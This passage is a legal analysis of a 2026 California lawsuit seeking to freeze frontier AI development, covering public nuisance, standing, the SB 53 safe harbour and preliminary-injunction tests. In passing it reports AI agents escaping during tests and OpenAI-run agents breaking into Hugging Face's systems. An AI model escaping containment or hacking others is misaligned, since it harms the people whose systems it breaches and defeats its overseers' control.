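The best precedent for the plaintiffs is *People v. ConAgra* (2017). Ten California cities and counties sued over lead paint that companies had advertised decades earlier for use inside homes. A trial judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to remove the hazard. The Court of Appeal upheld their liability for homes built before 1951 but reversed it for later ones, because too little evidence linked those homes to the companies' promotion. The companies eventually settled for $305 million.

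The court accepted that a lawful product could create a public nuisance, and that the community had a shared interest in homes that didn't poison children. It also treated the fund as a way to prevent future harm, since many of the children it would protect had not yet been exposed. All of this helps the November plaintiffs. But the lead paint was already on the walls, and scientists agreed that it was dangerous. The companies were liable because they had promoted a use they knew was harmful, and merely making or selling the paint would not have been enough. The court made them pay to clean up a hazard and did not have to decide whether an industry should stop developing its products.

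Courts in other states have been less receptive. Rhode Island's Supreme Court threw out a similar lead-paint verdict in 2008. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court reversed a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioids. The majority thought that a manufacturer seldom violates a public right by selling a product, that it has no control over the product after the sale, and that it could otherwise remain liable forever. It also said that regulating such products was a job for the legislature and the executive.

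Oklahoma's decision doesn't bind California, where *ConAgra* favors plaintiffs. But Californian judges have still required specific evidence in opioid cases. In 2021 an Orange County judge, Peter Wilson, ruled for four drug makers after a trial because the plaintiffs had not proved that the companies' marketing led to improper prescriptions. The next year a federal judge, Charles Breyer, found that Walgreens had contributed to a public nuisance in San Francisco by filling prescriptions for years without properly investigating suspicious ones. Walgreens had specific legal duties to check those prescriptions, and the city could show the harm that followed when it failed to do so. The AI plaintiffs will struggle to produce equally specific evidence about models that don't exist yet.

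Judges have also disagreed about social media. School districts sued Meta, TikTok and others over the cost of dealing with students' compulsive use of their platforms. In June 2024 Carolyn Kuhl, a state judge in Los Angeles, dismissed the districts' claims, largely because their costs derived from injuries to students. In November 2024 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge who later presided over Musk's trial, let most of the districts' nuisance claims go ahead. Neither ruling binds the judge in San Francisco, but Kuhl's reasoning is still worrying for the nonprofits, because a school that has to hire counsellors has a more direct complaint than a group that had to change its campaign plans.

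### Is this product regulation under another name?

Product liability law already governs when a manufacturer must pay for harm from a dangerous product, and it normally requires that someone was injured. If every hazardous product could also be a public nuisance, plaintiffs could avoid those rules, and judges would be setting safety standards for entire industries. California courts share this concern. In *City of Modesto Redevelopment Agency v. Superior Court*, a 2004 case about dry-cleaning solvents, the Court of Appeal held that a manufacturer doesn't create a nuisance just by selling a solvent that others spill, though it could be liable if it told customers to dispose of the solvent improperly.

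This objection is strong against the plaintiffs' claims about bioweapons, which depend on what users might do with a model, but weaker against their claims about escaping agents. OpenAI was running the models that attacked Hugging Face on its own systems and had not sold them to anyone, which makes the attack much more like pollution from a factory than the sale of a defective product. A developer that serves its models over the internet can also restrict or withdraw them, so Oklahoma's point about losing control after the sale applies only to models whose weights anyone can download.

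The plaintiffs prefer a broader reply, that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable, according to the complaint as quoted by Hindustan Times. This comparison supports a licensing law better than an injunction, because other industries have regulators. A drug company, for example, cannot sell a new drug until the government has reviewed its trials, and that review doesn't depend on anyone suing for public nuisance.

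### Can future harm be a nuisance?

When Tam Hunt sued OpenAI in federal court in Hawaii in 2025, the company argued that public nuisance does not cover "potential and abstract harm that may result from the use of a lawful product" (MLex, *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments*, 2025). Hunt replied that Hawaii's courts already had the framework to prevent irreversible technological harm, citing their public trust decisions and a 2024 settlement (MLex, *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied*, 2025). That reply is little help in San Francisco, because the public trust doctrine mostly concerns a state's duty to protect natural resources and a settlement sets no precedent.

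The November plaintiffs have better arguments. The UCL expressly covers practices that a company "proposes" to engage in. Courts can also stop a nuisance before it does any damage. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical-waste landfill and remove the waste, because the landfill sat partly above an abandoned coal mine and was likely to leak or explode. The operator had state permits, and nobody had yet been hurt. The plaintiffs argue, in text reprinted by Orlando Advocate, that California law lets them seek a freeze without waiting for a "mass casualty event".

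However, experts in the Illinois case could examine a particular site and explain what would probably happen there. Judges are less willing to act on fear alone. In *San Diego Gas & Electric v. Superior Court* (1996), the California Supreme Court blocked a family's nuisance claim over electromagnetic fields from power lines, partly because the state's regulator had found no good evidence that the fields were dangerous. The AI companies can't cite a regulator that has cleared their models, and their executives have said the danger is real. But the executives could be wrong, and the plaintiffs still have to persuade a judge that catastrophe is likely enough to support a nuisance claim.

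The case therefore depends on the incidents that have already happened. They let the plaintiffs argue that the nuisance has begun and will get worse as models improve, which is easier to defend than a prediction about systems that don't exist yet. But a freeze becomes harder to justify as a judge relies more on these incidents. If the problem is that agents escape during tests, the obvious remedy is to order the companies to contain them properly. In *Anderson v. Souza* (1952), a dispute about a private airport, the California Supreme Court held that an injunction against a nuisance should go no further than necessary to protect the people entitled to it. To get a freeze, the plaintiffs would need to prove that no lesser precaution would work.

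### Does SB 53 give the companies a safe harbour?

*Cel-Tech* is also the source of the companies' most distinctive defence, known as the safe harbour. A plaintiff cannot use the UCL to challenge conduct if the Legislature has permitted it, or has considered it and decided that nobody should be able to sue.

The companies could say that California made such a decision in 2025 when it enacted SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million (Faegre Drinker, 2025), and only the attorney general can seek penalties for violations. It does not limit how capable a model may be. The Legislature therefore considered catastrophic risk from AI directly and chose disclosure over a ban. A year earlier, the governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047.

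But *Cel-Tech* distinguishes failing to forbid something from permitting it. The court said that a statute against robbery doesn't make murder lawful. SB 53 doesn't say that a developer who publishes a framework may build whatever it likes, and it describes its duties as adding to those under other laws. The veto of SB 1047 doesn't help developers much either, because the test under *Cel-Tech* is what the Legislature decided, and the Legislature voted for the bill.

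The companies might also invoke Civil Code section 3482, under which nothing done "under the express authority of a statute" can be a nuisance. California courts read this narrowly. In *Greater Westchester Homeowners Association v. City of Los Angeles* (1979), the California Supreme Court held that laws allowing the city to run an airport didn't excuse it from liability for the noise. SB 53 provides even less authority for building dangerous models than those laws provided for airport noise.

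The safe harbour therefore looks weak as a complete defence. The companies may do better to use SB 53 to argue that a freeze would be unwise. The plaintiffs themselves invoke a state policy of promoting the safe development of frontier AI, and the companies can reply that this policy assumes development will continue. Even a judge who was sure of their legal power to order a freeze might hesitate to impose something so much stricter than what the Legislature had just enacted.

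### The state's narrower claim

States are making public nuisance claims too. Within days of the nonprofits' suit, Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in the same court, also under the UCL and public nuisance law. Florida is separately suing the company to abate what its Attorney General calls "a dangerous public nuisance".

Bonta's claim avoids several of the nonprofits' problems. He is suing one company, chiefly over an attack that has already happened, which his complaint calls "entirely foreseeable". Section 3494 lets authorised public officials abate a public nuisance, so he doesn't have to show a special injury. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) explains why an attack on one company concerns everyone: the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". This is close to the ordinary reasoning in nuisance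 law that a factory's neighbours shouldn't have to buy filters because the factory won't.

If Bonta wins, a California court will have accepted that losing control of AI agents can be a public nuisance, which will make the nonprofits' first step much easier. But his win could also hurt them, because a judge who can, at the state's request, order OpenAI to improve its containment has less reason to stop five companies from building anything more capable.

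### What the companies have said

Meta declined to comment, and the other defendants didn't immediately respond to reporters. Bot Mutiny found no filed response as of 13 November. This was expected, because defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, which puts the first formal answers in mid-December at the earliest.

In August, three months before the suit, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg posted that people had feared every great technological change and had ended up more prosperous each time. The post is a reply to pessimism in general and doesn't address the escaped agents. Other defendants may find their recent statements awkward. In October Altman, Amodei and Musk voiced support for an industrywide slowdown, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Their lawyers can fairly argue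 that a company may favour slowing down together with its rivals without conceding that carrying on is illegal, but the plaintiffs will surely quote the statements.

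## Who can sue over a disaster that has not happened?

Probably nobody can sue in federal court over the risk of extinction alone, because federal judges require an injury that is personal and either present or imminent. California's state courts require much less. Under the UCL, a nonprofit may be able to sue because its staff spent working hours responding to a company's conduct, and the November 2026 plaintiffs claim roughly that injury. Separate rules govern who can sue to enforce a charity's purpose, and they depend on the plaintiff's relationship with the charity.

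### What federal judges require

The Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court held in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) that plaintiffs must therefore show a concrete injury that affects them personally and has already happened or is imminent. They must also show that the injury results from the defendant's conduct and that a court order is likely to prevent or repair it. Lawyers call this last requirement redressability.

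The conservationists who sued in *Lujan* believed that American-funded projects overseas threatened endangered animals. Two of their members had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see the animals' habitats and meant to go back, but had no date in mind. The Court ruled against them because "some day" intentions were not enough. Justice Kennedy agreed, but admitted that requiring them to buy plane tickets might seem trivial.

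A lawsuit over the risk of extinction would have trouble meeting all three requirements. Nobody knows whether or when extinction would happen, and it would injure the plaintiff in the same way as everyone else. Several companies are building similar systems, so it is hard to say which would cause it. And if a judge stopped one company, another might build the same model a few months later.

The Court sensibly wants to keep judges out of disagreements that elected officials should settle. But its rule may perversely leave no one able to sue a company that endangers everybody equally, even though a farmer could clearly sue a company that poisoned the farm's well.

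### How likely must the harm be?

*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) is the hardest precedent for anyone suing over future harm. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they often spoke with people abroad whom the government might be watching. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" to give them standing to sue. The plaintiffs were guessing that the government would target their contacts, use this law to do it, get a secret court's approval, succeed in intercepting the messages, and pick up the plaintiffs' own words. Some had paid to fly overseas to talk in person, but the Court held that they could not create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative harm.

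A claim about an engineered pandemic has the same weakness. Somebody would have to build a more capable model, and somebody else would have to get around its safeguards, use its advice to make a working pathogen, and release that pathogen. A claim about escaping AI agents requires less speculation because agents have already escaped.

The Court has not applied "certainly impending" consistently, though. It conceded in a footnote in *Clapper* that a "substantial risk" of harm had sometimes been enough. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), for example, growers of conventional alfalfa could sue over a genetically engineered variety because the risk of contamination meant they would have to pay to test their crops, even if the tests found nothing. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Court treated "certainly impending" and "substantial risk" as alternatives.

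Courts have not set a percentage that separates a substantial risk from a speculative one. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. let the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sue over a one-in-200,000 lifetime risk of skin cancer because a few of its nearly half a million members would probably get the disease. In 2007 the same court considered a challenge by Public Citizen to a federal standard for tyre-pressure warnings. Public Citizen argued that a stricter standard would prevent crashes. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, wrote that the group had to show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm. The court dismissed the case in 2008 because the group's evidence showed neither.

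Dario Amodei's 25% estimate that AI will go "really, really badly" is far higher than one in 200,000. If a judge believed it, the size of the risk would not be the main obstacle, but the plaintiffs would still have trouble because the estimate gives no date and everyone faces the same risk.

### Harm that everyone shares

*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) gives plaintiffs their best reply to the objection that everyone is in equal danger. The Supreme Court let Massachusetts challenge the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Rising seas threatened coasts everywhere, but the state owned a good deal of coastline, and the Court held that a widely shared risk can still injure a particular plaintiff. The Court was also lenient about redressability. It thought it was enough that regulating American cars would slow global warming, even though this would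 not stop it and emissions were growing in China and India.

A nonprofit cannot rely on all of this reasoning. The Court gave Massachusetts "special solicitude" because it was a state and because Congress had created a right to challenge the agency's decision. Massachusetts could also show that it was already losing land.

*Juliana v. United States* is less encouraging, and it binds federal judges in California and Hawaii. Twenty-one young people sued the federal government over policies that promoted fossil fuels. In 2020 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit accepted that some of them had personal injuries, including one who had left home because of water shortages. The panel also thought the plaintiffs might be able to prove that government policy had contributed to those injuries. But it ordered the case dismissed because no judge had the power to design and supervise the emissions plan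 they wanted. The case ended in March 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

Judge Josephine Staton, dissenting in *Juliana*, compared the government to one that shuts down its only defences while an asteroid approaches. She thought a court could offer real redress by slowing the damage, even without stopping it. The majority rejected her argument, which would suit a lawsuit over AI very well.

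Plaintiffs suing AI companies can still distinguish *Juliana* because they want a court to order private companies to stop doing something, which judges do far more often than they order a government to write a national plan. Suing five leading developers instead of one also makes redressability easier to show. The companies would reply that a freeze only gives developers elsewhere time to catch up. A delay might be worthwhile if researchers used it to make models safer, but in federal court the plaintiffs would have to show that researchers were likely to do so.

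### Two earlier attempts

In 2023 the Clarkson Law Firm filed a class action that combined a claim about catastrophe with one about a more ordinary injury. *P.M. v. OpenAI* alleged that OpenAI had scraped people's personal information from the internet to train its models. The plaintiffs also warned that AI could end in disaster, and asked for a temporary freeze on commercial access to OpenAI's products and on their commercial development. The suit, filed in federal court in California on 28 June, was one of several such suits within a fortnight, according to K&L Gates' *Recent Trends in Generative Artificial Intelligence Litigation in the United States* (2023).

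Taking someone's data is a more personal injury than exposing them to a risk that everyone shares, but it wasn't certain that courts would recognize it. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) suggested that plaintiffs who claimed a property interest in their personal information might look for support in a dissent by Justice Gorsuch, which is not binding law. The injury also didn't justify a freeze, since a judge could protect people's privacy by ordering OpenAI to delete their data.

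No judge ruled on any of this. The plaintiffs dropped the case that September but kept the right to refile, according to Techyes' *A lawsuit alleging privacy violations by OpenAI was dismissed*. Around the same time, K&L Gates observed that courts were sceptical of rhetoric about AI ending the world.

Tam Hunt's suit in Hawaii produced a ruling. After two years of trying to persuade state legislators to regulate AI, Hunt sued OpenAI in 2025 without a lawyer. He wanted its products kept out of Hawaii until it adopted safety measures it had endorsed, such as devoting 20% of its computing power to safety research, as it had once promised. In Scientific American, he argued that the state's isolated economy would struggle to absorb lost jobs and that AI systems might misuse Hawaiian cultural knowledge. But Hunt had to show an injury to himself, not just to Hawaii.

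The plaintiff in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) argued that his expertise in AI safety gave him a personal stake. The judge, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, disagreed and dismissed his complaint on 17 September 2025. Midpage's summary, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), lists among her authorities *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), in which the Supreme Court held that long experience with a problem does not replace an injury. According to the summary, she also distinguished *Massachusetts v. EPA* as a case about rights that Congress had granted. The ruling looks correct under existing law, because understanding a danger better than other people does not make someone more exposed to it.

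The judge let Hunt amend most of his claims, and he filed a new complaint in October. She ordered OpenAI to respond to it and to his renewed request for an injunction. Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reports OpenAI's response that possible future harms were still not an injury and that an order against OpenAI alone would not prevent them. News coverage of the case seems to have stopped after that, with no report of a final ruling.

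Hunt had called the federal courts "an appropriate venue" for his case, but filing there probably hurt him, because Hawaii's own courts are more generous about standing in matters of public interest. Federal judges in Hawaii are strict about standing even with powerful plaintiffs. In April 2026, one of them ruled against the United States government's attempt to stop Hawaii from suing oil companies over climate change. According to ELR's *United States v. Hawaii* (2026), she found that the government's prediction of how a future lawsuit might harm it was not a concrete injury.

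### Can a nonprofit spend its way into court?

An organisation can avoid some of these problems by claiming that the defendant injured the organisation itself. The idea comes from *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), in which the Supreme Court let a Virginia fair-housing group sue the owner of an apartment complex who had told Black applicants that nothing was available. The group helped people find homes, and it had spent money identifying and countering the discrimination. Many lower courts, including the Ninth Circuit, came to accept that a group was injured whenever it diverted resources to fight conduct that frustrated its mission, a test almost any advocacy group could meet.

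The Supreme Court ended this in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Medical associations opposed to abortion had challenged the government's decision to relax its rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. They had carried out studies, filed petitions and educated the public, diverting resources from their other work. Kavanaugh, by then a justice, wrote for a unanimous Court that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against the defendant. *Havens* was different because the landlord's lies had directly interfered with the fair-housing group's counselling service. Kavanaugh compared the group to a shop that had received defective goods from a manufacturer.

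He also accepted that sometimes nobody will have standing, and that opponents of a policy must then take their case to voters and elected officials. The decision nearly rules out a federal lawsuit by a group that writes reports about dangerous AI and briefs officials on it. A group that provided a service would have a better chance of establishing standing if AI agents had broken that service.

### California's easier test

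State courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing. Until 2004, anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) on behalf of the general public, and some lawyers used it to pressure small businesses into settling. Voters then approved Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property" as a result of the challenged practice.

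In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court decided that staff time can meet this test. The association, which represents doctors, objected to an Aetna policy that discouraged them from referring patients outside the insurer's network. It said its staff had spent more than 250 hours responding to the policy before it sued. As Mondaq's *California Supreme Court Expands Ability Of Public Interest And Non-Profit Trade Groups* explains, the court reasoned that an organisation has finite resources, so hours spent on one project must come from another or from extra staff. It made no difference that the employees would have received the same salary anyway.

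However, the court required the group to have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, and the practice must threaten that mission. Hours spent preparing the lawsuit don't count, because otherwise any plaintiff could gain standing by hiring a lawyer.

The loss can be very small. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court described the necessary injury as an "identifiable trifle". A plaintiff who passes the test can seek an injunction that protects the public at large, as the same court confirmed in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017). A nonprofit whose only loss was a few days of staff time could therefore ask a court to freeze an entire industry. Defendants can fairly complain that this is close to the situation voters tried to end in 2004. But even if the plaintiff has standing, the judge must still decide whether the harm justifies an injunction.

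The companies' best argument is that California's test for standing should narrow because the federal test has. Proposition 64 included a statement that voters wanted to stop lawyers from suing without a client who had been injured under "the standing requirements of the United States Constitution". The Aetna ruling also drew on *Havens* and later federal cases, a year before the Supreme Court narrowed them. A trial judge in San Francisco has to follow the Aetna ruling until the state's highest court changes it, so the argument is mainly one for appeal, where it might well succeed.

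The first test may come from LASST, Tyler Whitmer's group, which sued OpenAI in the same San Francisco court on 29 September 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. Its suit also relies on the UCL, but bases the claim on California's anti-hacking law instead of nuisance law. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST does not believe it has been hacked by anyone's AI. Whitmer said he decided that somebody should sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue and agreed to be bought by the chipmaker Nvidia.

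LASST bases its standing on the claim that it diverted staff and money (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes LASST's claim that staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society and the public, in three briefings so far. That is far less time than the doctors' association spent, but probably enough to count as an identifiable trifle. A bigger problem is that LASST exists to do legal work on dangerous technology, so OpenAI, which calls the suit "completely without merit", can argue that the briefings were LASST's normal work or preparation for the lawsuit.

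### Could the companies move the November case?

A company that wants the stricter federal rules might try removal, which means transferring a case from state to federal court. It normally has 30 days after receiving the complaint to do so. But it can remove only a case that the plaintiff could have filed in federal court.

One ground for removal to federal court is that the two sides come from different states. That is unlikely to work here because defendants generally cannot use it when any of them is based in the state where the plaintiff sued, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all based in California. The other ground is that the claim depends on federal law. The nonprofits pleaded a single claim under a California statute, probably to avoid removal on this ground.

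Anthropic tried something similar when Reddit sued it in San Francisco in June 2025 for scraping posts. It moved the case to federal court within days, arguing that Reddit's claims were really about copyright. The federal judge rejected that argument and sent the case back on 30 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Court Holds State Tort And Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026). By then the case had spent nearly ten months in federal court. A similar delay would hurt the nonprofits, who want a freeze before the next models arrive.

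Removal would also be awkward for the companies, because the party that removes a case has to show that the federal court may hear it. The companies would therefore have to argue that the nonprofits had suffered a real injury. If the judge found that the nonprofits had no federal standing, the judge would have to return the case to San Francisco rather than dismiss it. So removal could delay the case, but it would not let the companies use *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* to end it.

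### The four plaintiffs

Boston 25 News reports that the four groups claim to have diverted resources from planned work to address "acute harms" threatened by each company's models. Hayes's *Nonprofits Allege OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic Can't Control Their AI* quotes their phrase "near-daily crises" and says they moved money and staff. This argument would almost certainly fail in federal court because it closely resembles the one the medical associations made in 2024. Each group has a reasonable chance of getting past a demurrer in state court. It would later need timesheets and budgets to prove its losses, and the difficulties would differ for each group.

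Public Citizen's main advantage is its long history. Its mission plainly predates the dispute, and it runs so many other campaigns that it should easily identify work it gave up. It also has the best federal argument of the plaintiffs because it could try to sue on behalf of its members, though the tyre case shows how hard that would be. Its weak point in state court is causation, because it has been writing to officials about OpenAI since January 2024, long before any agents escaped. The companies will ask how much of this work it would have done anyway.

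Frontier AI obviously threatens the mission of the Alliance for Secure AI, but the group was founded in 2025 to warn people about frontier AI, so it is hard to see what work the recent incidents diverted it from. It would need to show, for instance, that it cancelled a planned campaign on one issue because it had to respond to an attack.

Heat Initiative should be able to show diversion easily, because working on escaping AI agents takes time away from its work on children's safety online. Connecting its mission to the freeze is harder. In the coalition's announcement, reprinted by Orlando Advocate, its chief executive, Brooke Istook, complained about chatbots that push children toward suicide and AI tools that make sexual abuse images of them. Existing models do these things, and the proposed order would let the companies keep selling those models. Istook also said that existing protections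 for children would not be enough if the companies built AI they could not control, which fits the lawsuit better but is a prediction.

Irreplaceable Education Fund seems to be the plaintiff whose concerns least match the lawsuit. Phil Aroneanu, who runs it, spoke in the same announcement about jobs, schooling and electricity bills. These are real grievances about AI, but the lawsuit describes dangers to public health and computer systems. The companies will probably also ask how long the fund had been working on AI before it sued.

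The case can continue as long as one of the four nonprofits has standing. But each has to connect its own lost hours to each defendant, and that connection looks hardest to show for Google, Meta and SpaceX. If staff spent those hours on incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the other three companies can say that they didn't cause the loss.

A better plaintiff might be an organisation that had to protect itself. The nonprofits argue that hacking by AI systems forces companies and citizens to spend more on securing their networks, according to 24 Chasa's *Организации съдят пет AI гиганта с искане да спрат развитието на технологията*, a Bulgarian account of Politico's reporting. A hospital that had paid for stronger defences after agents tried to break in would have lost money directly and would not need to rely on the Aetna ruling. In federal court it would resemble the alfalfa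 growers, who had to pay for tests because of a substantial risk. But it would have to be willing to sue, and its injury would be a much stronger basis for an order to contain agents than for an order to stop building more capable models.

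## How do judges weigh a disputed chance of catastrophe?

Judges have mostly avoided weighing it. In four earlier cases about nuclear tests, engineered bacteria and a particle collider, judges ruled on standing, environmental procedure or national security, and none decided how likely the disaster was. The November 2026 plaintiffs may force a judge to consider the risk itself. They want an immediate injunction, Athrappully reports, and a judge can't grant one before trial without comparing the harm of acting with the harm of waiting.

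### The tests for a preliminary injunction

In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.*, Roberts (2008) wrote that plaintiffs seeking a federal court order before trial must show that they are likely to win at trial, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the order is in the public interest. Harm is irreparable if money paid after the trial could not make up for it.

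*Winter* concerned Navy training off southern California, where environmental groups said sonar injured whales and other marine mammals. Lower courts had restricted the training because they saw a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court held that a possibility was not enough. It also thought the need to find enemy submarines plainly outweighed any injury to whales, and it accepted senior officers' predictions about how the restrictions would affect training. Justice Ginsburg dissented, preferring a sliding scale that would let a plaintiff with a very strong legal case get an injunction by showing a lower likelihood of harm.

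Part of the sliding scale survives in the western states. In *Alliance for Wild Rockies v. Cottrell*, a dispute about a timber sale, Fletcher (2011) kept the rule that a plaintiff who raises only "serious questions" about the merits can still get an injunction if the hardships tip sharply in its favour. But even that plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, which is a serious obstacle for anyone suing over catastrophic risk. If the chance of a disaster before trial is 1%, few people would call the disaster likely, however terrible it would be. A federal judge could much more easily find it likely that AI agents will break into somebody else's computers again.

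California state judges will hear the November case unless the companies move it to federal court. They weigh how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial and whether refusing the order would hurt the plaintiff more than granting it would hurt the defendant. Strength on one factor can make up for weakness on the other, but the California Supreme Court held in *Butt v. State of California* (1992) that the plaintiff must have at least "some possibility" of winning. An enormous harm can therefore make up for a doubtful legal claim more easily in California courts than in federal court.

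In a 1991 ruling excerpted by Alexi, a California appeals court wrote that a preliminary injunction is meant to preserve the status quo until trial. The nonprofits could argue that the status quo is today's models, and the companies could argue that it is an industry that releases better ones every few months.

### Who pays if the judge was wrong?

A plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction normally has to post security, usually a bond, to compensate the defendant if the injunction proves mistaken. Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure leaves the amount to the judge, and federal judges in the western states sometimes ask public-interest groups for only a token sum. California is stricter. Section 529 of its Code of Civil Procedure makes security mandatory, and in *ABBA Rubber v. Seaquist* (1991) an appeals court told trial judges to base the amount on the harm a mistaken injunction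 would probably cause, including lost profits and legal fees.

The security for a freeze on five of the world's richest companies could be prohibitively expensive. If the judge put the companies' losses before trial at $10 billion and a bonding company charged 1% to guarantee that amount, the fee would be $100 million, about five times Public Citizen's annual revenue of nearly $20 million. The bonding company would probably want collateral as well. A California judge can waive security for plaintiffs who are too poor to provide it, but an organisation with that much revenue would struggle to qualify. The state's attorney general doesn't have to post security.

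A judge could set a low bond, but a wrongly enjoined defendant usually can't recover more than the bond. If the bond were $10,000, the companies would have to absorb nearly all their losses from the injunction, even if they went on to win the case.

### A formula for costly mistakes

Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, treated the preliminary injunction as a choice between two possible mistakes. The case had nothing to do with catastrophe. A maker of surgical staplers had dropped its American distributor, and the distributor wanted a judge to keep their contract alive until trial. It posted $5 million in security. Posner wrote that a judge should grant the injunction only if

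P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

Under Judge Posner's formula, a judge should grant a preliminary injunction if P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd. P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The left side is therefore the expected harm from wrongly refusing, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting. Posner allowed judges to add harm to other people to Hp or Hd, depending on which decision would cause it. The nonprofits would depend on this, since they themselves would lose only some staff time.

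The formula doesn't bind California's judges, though their two-factor test is close to it in substance. Posner offered the formula as an aid to analysis, not as a new legal standard. Judge Swygert objected in dissent that the majority had never assigned a number to any of its variables, and he predicted that lawyers would "dust off their calculators". He was right that nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula still helps show which facts matter.

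P depends largely on legal questions, such as whether nuisance law covers AI development at all. The chance of disaster is part of Hp, not P. If q is the extra chance of a catastrophe that a freeze until trial would remove, and L is the harm the catastrophe would cause, then Hp is roughly q × L.

Suppose, for illustration, that an engineered pandemic would cost $10 trillion (L) and a freeze until trial would cost the companies and their customers $20 billion (Hd).

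| Illustrative case | Chance of winning at trial (P) | Chance of disaster removed by a freeze (q) | Hp | P × Hp | (1 − P) × Hd | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $2 billion | $16 billion | Refuse |
| Greater danger | 20% | 1 in 100 | $100 billion | $20 billion | $16 billion | Grant |
| Stronger legal claim | 70% | 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $7 billion | $6 billion | Grant |

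The two probabilities can rise together, because convincing evidence of danger would also help to prove a nuisance. But one can be high while the other is zero. Under the formula, a refusal is a mistake only if the plaintiffs had a legal right to the order. If no law forbade building the model that caused the pandemic, P would be zero and the formula would give the pandemic no weight.

Lichtman (2006), in *Irreparable Benefits*, argued that the usual analysis counts only half of the possible errors. Wrongly refusing a preliminary injunction harms the plaintiff, but it can also give the defendant a benefit that no court can take back. His example is a company that continues research that turns out to infringe a patent. An AI developer that kept training models until it lost at trial would be in a similar position, because a judge could order it to delete the models but couldn't make its engineers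 forget what they had learned. The same argument also works against the nonprofits, because if they got a freeze and then lost, they would already have had months of delay to which they had no right.

### When the harm swamps everything else

The arithmetic changes when the feared catastrophe is human extinction. In *The Black Hole Case*, an article about lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider, Johnson (2009) tried to put a price on extinction. He valued a year of one person's life at $129,000, then multiplied by six billion people and by the five billion years before the Sun destroys the Earth, to get $3.87 septillion, or 387 followed by 22 zeros.

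Suppose that the nonprofits had only a 1% chance of winning at trial, and that a freeze would remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction. With Johnson's price, the left side of Posner's formula would be about $39 billion and the right side about $20 billion, so the judge should grant the freeze.

Critics reasonably see this as a defect. If odds of one in a trillion are enough, a plaintiff needs only to describe a catastrophe that nobody can completely rule out, and the quality of the evidence hardly matters. Johnson warned that judges would become "marionettes" for anyone who objected to a project too complicated for laypeople to follow. He also showed that the expected loss depends heavily on wording. Two physicists had concluded that the collider posed "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The expected loss is zero if that means zero risk, but infinite if it means one in a trillion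 and extinction is an infinite loss.

Posner had weighed the costs and benefits of an earlier collider on Long Island in a book. He priced extinction at $600 trillion and found that the machine's costs and risks exceeded its benefits by $100 million. Johnson reran the numbers, valuing a life at $35,000 instead of $50,000 and the research at $350 million a year instead of $250 million, and the loss became a gain of $1.1 billion. He added that American tort law traditionally awards nothing for death itself, so a lawyer could argue that the cost of a quick end to the world is zero.

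The freeze might also carry its own small chance of catastrophe. For example, it might let a less careful developer take the lead, or it might delay a vaccine that AI would have helped to design. Those losses would belong on the right side of the formula. With immense harms on both sides, the judge would have to know which tiny probability was larger, which nobody could determine.

Courts can keep such claims out by setting minimum requirements before weighing anything. Lichtman thought that a preposterous legal claim should fail whatever the harm. In *Maxim's v. Badonsky*, the Seventh Circuit repeated an earlier statement that the chance of winning must be "better than negligible". But these requirements apply to P, the plaintiff's chance of winning, and a plaintiff can have a respectable legal claim about a far-fetched danger. *Winter*'s rule is more effective because it applies to the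 harm itself.

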